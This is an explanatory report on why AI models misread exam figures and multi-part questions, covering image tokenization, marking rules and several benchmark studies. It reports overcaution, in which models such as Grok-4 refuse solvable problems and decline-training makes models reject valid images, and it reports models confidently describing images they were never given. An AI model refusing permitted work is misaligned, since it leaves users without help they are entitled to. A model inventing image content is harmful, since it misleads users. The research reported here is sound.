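# Why language models fail on diagram-dependent and multi-part questions, and what this says about their reliability

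## What figure questions and multi-part questions ask of a language model

A diagram-dependent question is an exam question whose answer needs information that a reader can get only from the figure. A multi-part question has subparts, usually lettered (a), (b), (c), and the later ones use the results of earlier ones. Mathematics and science exams often combine the two, with several subparts that draw on one graph or circuit. Large language models get uneven results on such questions. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models earned gold-medal scores on recent physics olympiad exams, yet a model can misread a graph in a school exam, or contradict in part (d) what it worked out in part (a). These failures have different sources, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the model receives as input and how it writes an answer.

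### Text, token by token

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer replaces each token with an ID number. Developers train the model to give a high probability to the token that comes next at each point in a text. This training needs no human labels because, as the machine-learning author Raschka notes, the right answers are already in the text. To write a reply, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. The software picks one, adds it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer text.

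A language model's working becomes part of its input as it writes. If it has written "acceleration = 2 m/s²" under (a), that line is still in the input when it reaches (c), which makes a matching number there more likely. The match isn't guaranteed, because the model has no separate store of settled results that later lines must follow. A wrong number also stays in the input and affects later parts in the same way. All this applies to reasoning models too, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. The next token is usually chosen partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question can end in a different answer.

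### Images, patch by patch

A language model represents each token ID as a vector, a long list of numbers. A vision-language model also takes images, using an added component that converts images into vectors of the same length. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this process for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, forming a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. A neural network called the vision encoder produces a vector for each patch. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a last step converts the remaining 256 vectors to the length the language model uses. Each of these "visual tokens" covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

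Other designs differ in detail. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. The system also passes features from earlier stages of the encoder directly into the first layers of the language model to preserve more of the visual information. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the previous generation, Qwen 2.5 VL, in which the image vectors simply join the text vectors in the input and the language model treats both alike.

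On a graph whose velocity axis runs from 0 to 12 m/s over 672 pixels, one metre per second covers 56 pixels, the height of a single visual token in Gemma 3. If the same graph appears in the corner of a worksheet at a quarter of the height, each token covers four metres per second. A token's vector can still record where the line passes within its square, so a coarse grid does not make a misreading inevitable. But the encoder must have learnt to keep that information, and the language model must have learnt to use it.

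Resizing an image can remove detail before the model processes it. Current Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input, gives a limit of 1,568 patches per image on older models and 4,784 on Claude 4.7 and later. In Anthropic's example, a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels needs 2,145 patches, so under the lower limit the system shrinks it to 924 by 1307, along with any small tick marks on it. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For its GPT-6 Astra, the "high" detail setting reduces an image of 2048 by 2048 pixels to 1600 by 1600, while the default setting does not resize it. OpenAI's guide also warns that models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, and Anthropic's describes Claude's outputs about position in an image as approximate.

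A text-only model takes no images, so it depends on what someone writes about the figure. Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, draw on accessibility guidelines for people who cannot see a diagram. The description of a mathematical figure should name the points, lines and axes, state the relations between them, and make scales and units clear. A model can calculate from "A straight line from 2 m/s at 0 s to 10 m/s at 4 s" but not from "A graph of velocity against time". Whoever wrote the more detailed description has already read the graph, so a text-only model's score on described figures measures only inference.

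### Required, useful and decorative figures

Many questions come with a figure that the solver doesn't need. Croteau and Heffernan classify figures in school mathematics by whether the text alone leads to a unique answer without added assumptions. A figure is Required if it supplies at least one quantity or relation that the solution needs and the text lacks. If a solver would have to assume that a shape is symmetrical, or guess the scale of an axis, to get the answer from the text, the figure still counts as Required. A figure is Useful if the text suffices and the figure repeats part of it in a helpful form. The other labels are Not Required, which includes decorative figures, and Insufficient, a catch-all.

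Whether a figure is required, useful or decorative depends on the text as well as the figure, so adding one sentence can change its category. Suppose a question shows a velocity-time graph and begins, "The graph shows the motion of a 3 kg body." The graph is required. If the text adds that the velocity rises steadily from 2 m/s to 10 m/s in 4 s, the graph is only useful. If a photograph of a trolley then replaced the graph, the photograph would be decorative. Croteau and Heffernan call the line between required and useful a matter of judgment.

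Yu and colleagues classify olympiad problems by what the figure contains. An illustration figure depicts a situation that the text already describes, so it is seldom needed to solve the problem. A variable figure, such as a labelled circuit, specifies key variables or a spatial arrangement. A data figure presents plots or measurements that appear nowhere in the text, so it is needed almost by definition.

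The distinction matters for any test of how well models use figures. When a figure is useful or decorative, a model can take a text shortcut, answering from the wording or from remembered facts without using the figure. A correct answer then doesn't show whether the model can read a graph. An image removal test checks for this by asking the same question with and without the figure.

### Subparts and a worked example

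Subparts can be independent or dependent. Five unrelated definitions under one heading are multi-part only in layout, and a mistake in one does not affect the next. Dependent subparts take an earlier result as input. The following question has both kinds. A velocity-time graph for a 3 kg body shows a straight line rising from 2 m/s to 10 m/s in 4 s. Only the graph gives the velocities and the time. The subparts ask for (a) the acceleration, (b) the distance travelled, (c) the resultant force and (d) the work done by this force.

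- (a) Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time: (10 − 2) / 4 = 2 m/s².
- (b) Distance is the area under the line, or the average velocity times the time: (2 + 10) / 2 × 4 = 24 m.
- (c) Force is mass times acceleration: 3 × 2 = 6 N.
- (d) Work is force times distance: 6 × 24 = 144 J.

Subparts (a) and (b) can be solved independently, but both require the graph. The usual method uses the answer to (a) to solve (c), and the answers to (b) and (c) to solve (d). Subpart (d) can also be solved directly from the graph, because the work equals the gain in kinetic energy: ½ × 3 × (10² − 2²) = 144 J. When a question has a second method like this, it provides a check on the first.

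Suppose one model misreads the top of the line as 9 m/s. Another reads the graph correctly and gets (a) and (b) right, but in (c) it uses an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², perhaps from dividing 10 by 4 without first subtracting the body's initial velocity.

| Subpart | Correct answer | 10 m/s read as 9 m/s | 2.5 m/s² used in (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Acceleration | 2 m/s² | 1.75 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| (b) Distance | 24 m | 22 m | 24 m |
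| (c) Force | 6 N | 5.25 N | 7.5 N |
| (d) Work | 144 J | 115.5 J | 180 J |

The misreading is a perception error, a wrong reading of the figure rather than a wrong inference from a correct one. It makes all four answers wrong, but they still agree with one another. Even the energy check passes, since ½ × 3 × (9² − 2²) is 115.5 J. Rechecking the working can't reveal the mistake, so finding it requires looking at the graph again.

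The answer to (a) gives an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the working for (c) uses 2.5 m/s², so a reader who has never seen the graph can tell that one of them must be wrong. The energy check also fails, because one method gives 180 J and the other gives 144 J.

### Error carried forward

Examiners faced this problem long before language models existed. If a pupil makes a mistake in part (a) but does everything afterwards correctly, a key that lists only the right answers takes off marks for the same mistake repeatedly. A marking rule called "error carried forward" gives credit for later subparts worked correctly from an earlier wrong result. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* explains that the rule stops a learner from losing marks more than once for one mistake, and limits it to marks that are labelled "e.c.f." in the scheme. The label "c.a.o." means that only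 the correct answer is accepted.

The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), in *Physics* (2022), works through a question much like the one above, about a 450 kg car. The candidate uses a wrong time in (a), gets 3.0 m/s², and scores one mark out of three, for choosing a suitable equation. In (b) the candidate multiplies 450 by 3.0 to find the force and scores all three marks. SQA makes an exception where the question paper supplies the value, as in "show that the acceleration is 2 m/s²", and the candidate must then use the printed number in later parts.

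Under these rules, with three marks for each subpart of the velocity-time question, the model that misread the graph gets one mark for (a) and full marks for (c) and (d). Its mark for the distance depends on its method, because SQA lets a candidate carry forward a wrong final answer from an earlier subpart without losing more marks, but counts a wrong intermediate value as a new mistake if the candidate reuses it. A model that finds the distance from the average velocity, (2 + 9) / 2 × 4, has reused the misread 9 and gets one mark. A model that puts its own acceleration into the distance formula, 2 × 4 + ½ × 1.75 × 4², has carried forward a final answer and gets three. Both methods give 22 m, but the total is 8 out of 12 with the first and 10 with the second. The English exam board AQA has a simpler rule, that an error in a structured question should be penalised only once, which would give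 10 with either method.

The model that contradicts itself also scores 10 out of 12. It loses two marks in (c), where its 2.5 m/s² does not come from an earlier answer, and then earns full marks in (d) for multiplying its own 7.5 N by 24 m.

The scores are very different under an answer-only key. The misreading model gets zero out of four and the self-contradicting model gets two. Such a key cannot distinguish one misread number from four unrelated mistakes, while error carried forward can give a faulty reading and a faulty inference the same total. The better rule depends on what the marker wants to find out. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands Newton's second law should credit 5.25 N, but that answer is useless to someone who needs the actual force. For the exams that publish marking schemes, Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving each problem the higher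 of a mark for the final answer and a mark for the steps, so a correct final answer always earns full credit.

### pass@k and pass^k

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single run is a poor guide to its reliability. Researchers repeat the question and report one of two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. It suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which have to get the same request right every time. In both measures, k counts attempts at the whole task, not subparts.

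Suppose a model answers the velocity-time question correctly on 75% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts is correct (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three are correct (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the same pass^3 example. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, and the gap between them widens as the number of attempts grows.

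In practice nobody knows the true success rate of 75%, only that c out of n attempts were right. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt was right. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Both estimates assume that the attempts are interchangeable, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) ties to the condition that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. Exam questions easily meet this condition if each attempt starts in a fresh conversation.

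Researchers then average pass@3 and pass^3 over all the questions in a test, and these averages can separate consistent faults from random ones. A model that always reads one graph correctly and always misreads another scores 50% on accuracy, pass@3 and pass^3. A model that reads each graph correctly half the time has the same accuracy, but a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%.

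## School mathematics problems with the figure shown and removed

An image removal test is easy to run, but its result depends on how much of the figure's information is also in the text. Many mathematics questions repeat in words what the figure shows, so the figure is useful but not required. In *MATHVERSE*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much of early vision-language models' performance came from this repetition.

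### Six versions of each problem

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,612 high-school problems on plane geometry, solid geometry and functions. They sorted the wording of each problem, apart from the question itself, into descriptions of what the diagram plainly shows, properties that take a closer look to see (such as two lines being parallel), and conditions such as "BC = 6". Annotators then made six versions of each problem by cutting text or moving it into the diagram. The scores below are for two models of that period on a sample of 788 problems.

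| Version | Text | Diagram | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Descriptions, properties, conditions, question | Yes | 63.1 | 42.8 |
| Text-lite | Properties, conditions, question | Yes | 56.6 | 37.7 |
| Text-only | Descriptions, properties, conditions, question | No | 60.3 | 47.9 |
| Vision-intensive | Conditions, question | Yes | 51.4 | 33.6 |
| Vision-dominant | Properties, question | Yes, with conditions written on it | 50.8 | 35.9 |
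| Vision-only | Almost none | Yes, with the whole problem written on it | 50.3 | 35.9 |

GPT-4V scored 6.5 points lower without the descriptive sentences but only 2.8 points lower without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max scored 5.1 points higher without the diagram. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models got most of their information from the text, and that misreading the diagram could spoil otherwise sound reasoning.

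However, the improvement without the diagram depends on the scoring, which gives 70% of the weight to intermediate steps, as judged by GPT-4V, and 30% to the final answer. Without the diagram, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, both wrote better steps but reached fewer correct answers. Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy on final answers fell from 30.7% to 28.9%. InternLM-XComposer2's fell from 22.3% to 16.5%, although its step-based score rose by 5.6 points.

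The text-only version keeps all the text of the text-dominant version, including the measurements, so it tests whether a model can solve a problem without a figure that largely repeats the text. Testing what a model does when a number appeared only in the missing figure requires a different kind of problem.

### Finding problems that require their figure

Croteau and Heffernan took 541 problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a middle-school curriculum. Each problem had one figure and one answer that a program could check. Using the categories described earlier, one of the two researchers labelled 376 problems Required, 122 Useful, 26 Not Required and 17 Insufficient.

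A second rater labelled 153 of the problems without seeing the first set of labels. The two agreed on 72% of them across the four categories. On the distinction that matters most for the experiment, Required or not, they agreed on 135 problems, or 88%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since two raters who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

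κ = (0.882 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four-way kappa was lower, at 0.59. However, the most common disagreement (17 of the 43 cases) was between Useful and Not Required, which does not affect the 376. The raters split between Required and Insufficient on 11 problems and between Required and Useful on six. The sample deliberately included the known borderline cases, so it was probably harder to label than the full set.

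Croteau and Heffernan also used the models' answers to find labelling mistakes. Whenever a model answered a Required problem correctly without its figure, they reread the text. They moved six problems to Useful, including one about a boy who starts with $15 and saves $5 a week, where the text alone gives the equation y = 5x + 15. They kept another 14 as Required because the right answer depended on an assumption, such as that a point lay midway along a number line from 0 to 6. Dropping problems that models could solve from the text might bias the test towards refusals, but six out of 382 is too few to matter much.

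### Accuracy and stability with the figure

Each of six models attempted the 376 problems three times with the figure and three times without. The models date from August 2024 to July 2025, so the scores come from an earlier generation than the models now in use. A problem counts as solved if the model got it right in at least two of the three runs.

| Model | Solved | Right in all three runs | Right at least once | Refused with figure | Refused without figure |
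|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 35.4% | 30.1% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 96.8% |
| Grok-2 Vision (December 2024) | 34.0% | 26.9% | 42.6% | 6.7% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 42.6% | 34.6% | 51.1% | 15.6% | 97.7% |
| o3 (April 2025), reasoning | 52.4% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 19.1% | 97.6% |
| o4-mini (April 2025), reasoning | 57.7% | 47.1% | 68.1% | 10.7% | 96.1% |
| Grok-4 (July 2025), reasoning | 40.2% | 33.5% | 48.1% | 31.7% | 98.9% |

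Two of the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, solved more than half the problems, while the models without reasoning training scored in the mid-30s to low 40s. Grok-4 is also a reasoning model but did no better than GPT-4.1. Much of its shortfall came from declaring problems unsolvable, which the prompt allowed and which Grok-4 did in nearly a third of its runs even with the figure supplied. When it answered, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 66% for o3, 65% for o4-mini and between 37% and 51% for the other three. The reasoning models come out ahead as a group on this measure, although it favours models that skip hard problems.

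Croteau and Heffernan found no statistically reliable difference between the reasoning models and the others (p = 0.197), but their test had little chance of finding one. It compared the observed difference with the differences produced by all 20 ways of dividing the six models into two groups of three. Even if every reasoning model had beaten every non-reasoning model, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.1.

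Results were fairly stable from run to run. On 79% to 85% of the problems, depending on the model, all three runs were right or all three were wrong. On 47% of the problems, o4-mini was right in all three runs (pass^3), and on 68% it was right in at least one (pass@3). If all the problems had been equally hard for it and the runs independent, its accuracy of 57.6% per run would have given a pass^3 of 19% and a pass@3 of 92%. Its failures were therefore mostly on the same problems each time, and asking again would usually have produced another failure.

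The models also tended to succeed on the same problems. All six got 61 problems right in every run, when fewer than one would be expected if their successes were unrelated. All six failed to solve another 113 problems, or 30% of the total. Some figures were evidently harder than others for all of these models, though Croteau and Heffernan leave a breakdown by type of figure to future work. The curriculum is public, so some of the shared successes could come from problems in the models' training data.

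### Refusals and guesses without the figure

Without the figure, every model refused in at least 95% of its runs. Of all 6,768 runs, 97 ended in a wrong answer and 101 in a right one. Being right in about half of the runs that gave an answer is a high rate for guesses at numbers and formulas, though Croteau and Heffernan call the right answers lucky. All 101 came from the 14 borderline problems that they had kept as Required, and none came from the other 362. The models seem to have answered mainly where a natural assumption, such as even spacing, happened to hold. Relying on such an assumption is a text shortcut, though the models rarely used it.

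In some of the wrong answers, a model treated incomplete text as complete. One problem asks for the perimeter of a picture frame that a boy makes by bending wire around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle. The figure shows the wire looping outwards in a row of semicircles, so the answer is 62.8 inches. Without the figure, o3 answered 36 inches, the perimeter of a plain rectangle. Grok-4 refused to answer and listed the path of the wire as missing information.

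### Misread figures behind right and wrong answers

To find out why models failed when the figure was shown, Croteau and Heffernan examined the 83 problems that one group of models, reasoning or non-reasoning, solved at least once and the other group never solved. The reasoning models were the successful group on 68 of these problems and the non-reasoning models on 15. For each problem, the raters compared one correct answer with one incorrect answer, without knowing which model had written each, and recorded the earliest error in the working.

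On the 68 problems that only reasoning models got right, 58 of the failed answers (85%) began with a misread figure, and nine were refusals. One graph showed a phone battery staying at 100% until two hours after noon, then falling to 40% by the fourth hour. GPT-4o measured the fall from the first hour instead of the second and got 20% per hour, while o4-mini used the right interval and got the correct 30%. Reasoning models also misread some figures. On a grid where a parallelogram's vertical sides were five squares tall, o4-mini counted seven and gave an area of 21 instead of 15.

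Models sometimes reached the right answer despite misreading the figure. Raters found misreadings in 15 of the 68 correct answers from reasoning models and in eight of the 15 correct answers from the other models. Grading only the final answer would miss all 23 cases.

These percentages describe problems chosen because the two groups of models disagreed. They exclude problems that every model got wrong, where the causes may differ. Only one rater coded all 68 problems. On the 15 that two raters coded, agreement on the non-reasoning models' answers was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.58.

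### Chemistry and biology in five input modes

Models answered far more questions without the figure in *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from Indian textbooks and exams for grades 9 to 12. The test presents each question in five ways to separate failures to read a figure from failures to use it. The table gives scores for GPT-5 and InternVL3-78B, an open model, both from 2025.

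| Input | GPT-5, chemistry | GPT-5, biology | InternVL3-78B, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure and question | 71.2% | 78.3% | 62.4% |
| Question only | 24.3% | 51.2% | 21.1% |
| One image with the question printed on it | 62.4% | 71.1% | 53.4% |
| Figure, question and an expert's notes on the figure | 79.1% | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| Question and the model's own description of the figure | 72.0% | 78.9% | 68.9% |

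Without the figure, GPT-5 kept about a third of its chemistry score but two thirds of its biology score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 kept almost the same proportions. The chemistry result may reflect little real knowledge, because random guessing on four-option questions would earn 25%.

Annotators had checked by hand that every question needed its figure. Yet one example from Kukreja and colleagues asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood from the body, which anyone who has studied biology can answer from memory. Multi-part questions are even harder to label. Another example shows the female reproductive system with parts marked A, B and C. Subpart (a) asks which hormone causes ovulation, (b) asks what happens to part B without fertilisation, and (c) asks about the role of the corpus luteum. Only (b) needs the figure, so labelling the whole question as needing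 it is wrong for (a) and (c).

The last row of the table comes from a two-step procedure in which the model first describes the figure without answering, then answers from the description alone. InternVL3-78B did 6.5 points better this way than when it worked directly from the figure, and the other open models also improved. Extra computation does not explain much of the gain. InternVL3-78B scored only 63.6% when it had both its description and the figure in the second step, and 64.7% when told to reason step by step. The two-step procedure made almost no difference for GPT-5. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that open models extract information from figures but then fail to use it. They suspect the fault is in the connection between the vision encoder and the language model, although scores alone are not enough to locate it.

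The row with the expert's notes is harder to interpret. Kukreja and colleagues treat the gain over the ordinary test as a measure of misread figures. But the notes for the reproductive system also give the answer to subpart (a), that luteinising hormone triggers ovulation. If other notes contain similar help, part of the gain comes from added knowledge.

### Geometry problems whose text is complete

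*GeoChallenge* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents about 90,000 program-generated geometry problems, each with a diagram and four statements to judge. Any number of the statements can be true, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the right ones, so guessing succeeds about 6% of the time. On a sample of 908 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 42.0% with the diagram and 36.2% without, while Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 38.6% with it and 51.2% without. Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), a text-only model, scored 75.6%, nearly matching GPT-5-nano, the best model with diagrams, at 75.9%. The results for o3 are unusable because its row of scores with the diagram is identical to o3-mini's without it.

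Gemini 3 Pro may have improved without the diagram because it finished more often, which would have little to do with geometry. With the diagram, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77% of the individual statements right but only 42% of whole problems, since one mistake makes the whole problem wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got just 43% of the statements right, close to its 39% for whole problems. This small gap suggests that many of its replies contained no usable answer and that most of the rest were entirely right.

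The text of every problem here fully specifies the figure, so the diagrams are Useful rather than Required by Croteau and Heffernan's definitions, and a model that reasons from the text is using a legitimate method. Human scores still fell from 94.7% to 42.9% when the diagram was missing. The two human testers had three minutes per problem. Without the diagram they would have had to sketch the figure themselves, while with it they could sometimes judge a statement by eye. College students' scores in the MathVerse experiment also fell, from 71% to 42%. Human solvers' need for a figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs it.

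### Why models refuse in one test and answer in another

Refusals in 97% of runs are hard to reconcile with the results of *Mirage*, in which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked questions in 20 subject areas about images they had not supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described details of the non-existent images, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard tests of image understanding, four models from 2025 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. *Mirage* used different problems, answer formats and prompts from Croteau and Heffernan's experiment, and each difference could explain part of the contrast.

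How much of its score a model keeps without the figure depends on the problems. With the same prompt and scoring, GPT-5 kept about twice as large a share of its score in biology as in chemistry. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared five commercial models across ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to scanned documents. The image added between 1 and 77 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the kind. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six open models fell to between 1% and 9% when the image was removed from questions written so that only the image contained the answer.

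Question writers can also leave clues to the answer without noticing. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, without the images. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The middle-school problems contain fewer such clues. For example, nothing in "Find the area of the parallelogram" suggests that the answer is 15.

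Models can use shortcuts even without multiple choice, although multiple choice makes guessing easier. *MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024) converted middle-school problems into questions with no answer options. GPT-4o still scored 27.6% without the figures, compared with 31.8% with them. Answer format therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores without figures in Croteau and Heffernan's experiment.

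The prompts differ sharply. Croteau and Heffernan told models to mark a problem as unsolvable if information was missing, and to list what they needed. They also appear to have left anonymised image tags in the text, which may have been a further hint. Kukreja and colleagues told models that no image was available, but asked for their best judgment, forbade hedging and scored refusals as wrong. Zhang, Fu and colleagues did not mention missing diagrams. A model that never refuses under the last two prompts might well refuse under Croteau and Heffernan's.

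Asadi and colleagues give the most direct evidence that prompt wording changes models' behaviour. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they posed the same questions as if the image were there. Instructions of the kind common in model testing also raised the rate at which most models described non-existent images to between 90% and 100%. If the GPT-5.1 result holds more widely, the question-only scores in the chemistry and biology test are probably too low, because the models in that test were told that the image was missing.

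But models do not always refuse when a prompt permits it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test that added "unknown" to the possible answers. With no image, four open models from the LLaVA, Gemma and Qwen3 families almost never chose it. Two of the four chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the image, so those two could use the option but did not treat a missing image as a reason to use it. These models are smaller than most that Croteau and Heffernan tested, and an extra option is a weaker cue than an instruction to report missing information.

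This evidence suggests that the problem determines whether a model can answer correctly without the figure, while the prompt and the model's training determine whether it tries to answer. No one has yet given the 376 problems to the same models with a prompt that discourages refusal. With such a prompt, the models would probably answer far more often, and nearly always wrongly.

### Training models to decline

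Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages models to answer without the image. Training data pairs questions with the right images, so a model gets no practice in responding to a missing or wrong one. Ignoring the image may also cost the model very little. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best one that uses it, and the difference is exactly

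H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. Suppose there are two possible answers and the image settles which is right. The difference is 1 bit if the wording leaves them equally likely, but only 0.29 bits if the wording already makes one of them 95% likely. In the second case, training does much less to make the model use the image.

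As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models further on questions paired with blank or wrong images, where the correct response was to point out the problem. This reduced the share of such questions that received unsupported answers from 45–88% across the models to 3–18%. The training also made models sometimes decline to answer when the image was valid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this on 3.5% to 25% of valid images across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

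The six models that attempted the middle-school problems show a similar trade-off. Those that most reliably noticed a missing figure were also the most likely to reject a problem whose figure was shown. Grok-4 refused most often both with and without the figure, and Grok-2 Vision refused least often in both conditions. The other four models fall in nearly the same order in both columns of the table.

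## Entrance and licensing exams: whether figure questions still stop models

Entrance and licensing exams include the figures, so they test how well a model uses a figure rather than how it responds when one is missing. They also have official answer keys, and some have results from thousands of human candidates. In 2024 and 2025, vision-language models lost many marks on the figure questions in such exams. By November 2026, the leading models lost almost none on South Korea's university entrance exam, although at least one free product still could not read some of the figures.

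### Physics concept tests in 2024

ChatGPT could not accept images until October 2023, so researchers testing it on physics before then had to describe the figures in words. In *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations* (2024), Polverini, Melin and colleagues tested the new ability on the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, which has 31 multiple-choice questions, 30 of them with circuits, field diagrams, graphs or other figures. They uploaded a screenshot of each question 60 times to ChatGPT-4 in April 2024 and 30 times to ChatGPT-4o in May. ChatGPT-4 scored 50.2% and ChatGPT-4o 59.8%, compared with an average of 53.4% among 12,214 students on a university course in the subject.

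Both chatbots often worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. When Polverini and colleagues marked the content of each answer and ignored the letter, the chatbots' scores rose to 60.7% and 67.0%. On one question, ChatGPT-4's score rose from 0% to 100%. Many of these mismatches came from questions whose options were lettered arrows. The chatbot would answer "to the left" and then give the letter of a neighbouring arrow. On another question, ChatGPT-4o described the correct graph every time but failed to pick it out from six.

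ChatGPT-4o's scores varied more from question to question than the students' did. It answered ten questions correctly on all 30 attempts and six others correctly on at most 20% of attempts, while the students' average per question ranged from 16% to 83%. As with the middle-school problems in the previous section, most failures were repeated failures on the same questions.

On the 14 questions that were hardest for ChatGPT-4o, it misread the figure in 136 of 420 responses (32%). In others, it made mistakes applying the physics to the spatial layout shown. Under the right-hand rule, for example, if the thumb points along the current in a wire, the fingers curl in the direction of the magnetic field around it. ChatGPT-4o sometimes described the wire and stated the rule correctly but still gave the wrong direction for the field.

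### South Korea's Earth Science I paper

South Korea's national university entrance exam is the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). Its Earth Science I exam has 20 five-option questions, worth 50 points in total, and relies heavily on maps, graphs and schematic diagrams. In many questions, the candidate judges three statements and picks the option that lists the true ones, so one wrong judgment can lose all the marks for that question. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (Ga and Chang, 2025) tested three models on the November 2024 exam: the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the May 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

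They supplied the exam paper in three ways. In the full-page version, each of the four pages was one image. In the next version, they cut the pages into a separate image for each question. In the most favourable version, they typed out the text and attached only the figures as images.

| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pages as images | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| One image per question | 9 | 8 | 28 |
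| Typed text, figures as images | 10 | 11 | 34 |

Random guessing would earn about 10 points, and about one time in five a guesser would get two or fewer questions right, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with full pages. Ga and Chang describe the two lowest full-page scores as worse than random, but it is safer to conclude that those two models were doing little more than guessing.

Some of the full-page errors came from misreading the question rather than from getting the earth science wrong. GPT-4o misread a question about the spectra of galaxies as one about meteorites, and Gemini 2.5 Flash misread the melting curve of rock as that of rock salt. Both then gave fluent explanations of the wrong problem. Resizing the images may have contributed, since each page measured about 3,509 by 4,963 pixels, but Ga and Chang did not test for this.

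Cutting up the pages doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so a large part of its trouble had come from finding and reading the questions. The other two models barely improved, even with typed text. Ga and Chang write that 34 points approaches the level of high-performing candidates, but they leave a detailed comparison with students to future research.

### Why the three models lost marks

Ga and Chang sorted the 36 wrong answers from the typed version into four main types. When an answer had two faults, they counted each as half.

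| Error type | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: misreading values or the meaning of a diagram | 15.5 | 43% |
| Reasoning: false premises, leaps of logic, confusion over space or time | 9 | 25% |
| Knowledge and generation: invented facts or skipped checks | 6 | 17% |
| Conceptual: applying the wrong principle to a correct reading | 5.5 | 15% |

All three models made a perception error on Question 13. A circular chart shows how the wind changed as a typhoon passed, and the candidate has to see whether the wind turned clockwise or anticlockwise. In the northern hemisphere, the wind turns clockwise at places to the right of a typhoon's path and anticlockwise at places to the left. No model answered correctly with any of the three kinds of input, and the models chose the same wrong option in seven of the nine attempts. Random guesses would rarely agree this often, so the models probably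 misread the chart in similar ways.

One of the reasoning errors was on question 17, where a table gives figures for ordinary matter, dark matter and dark energy, labelled A, B and C in no stated order. The candidate has to work out from the data which is which. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described how the density of each changes over time, but its answer started from the assumption that A was dark energy.

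In question 3, the candidate has to check on a graph of pressure and temperature whether rising rock crosses its melting curve. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given the graph but answered without checking it, relying on the recalled fact that rising mantle rock can melt as the pressure falls. Ga and Chang call this "process hallucination" and class it as a knowledge and generation error, but it is also a text shortcut.

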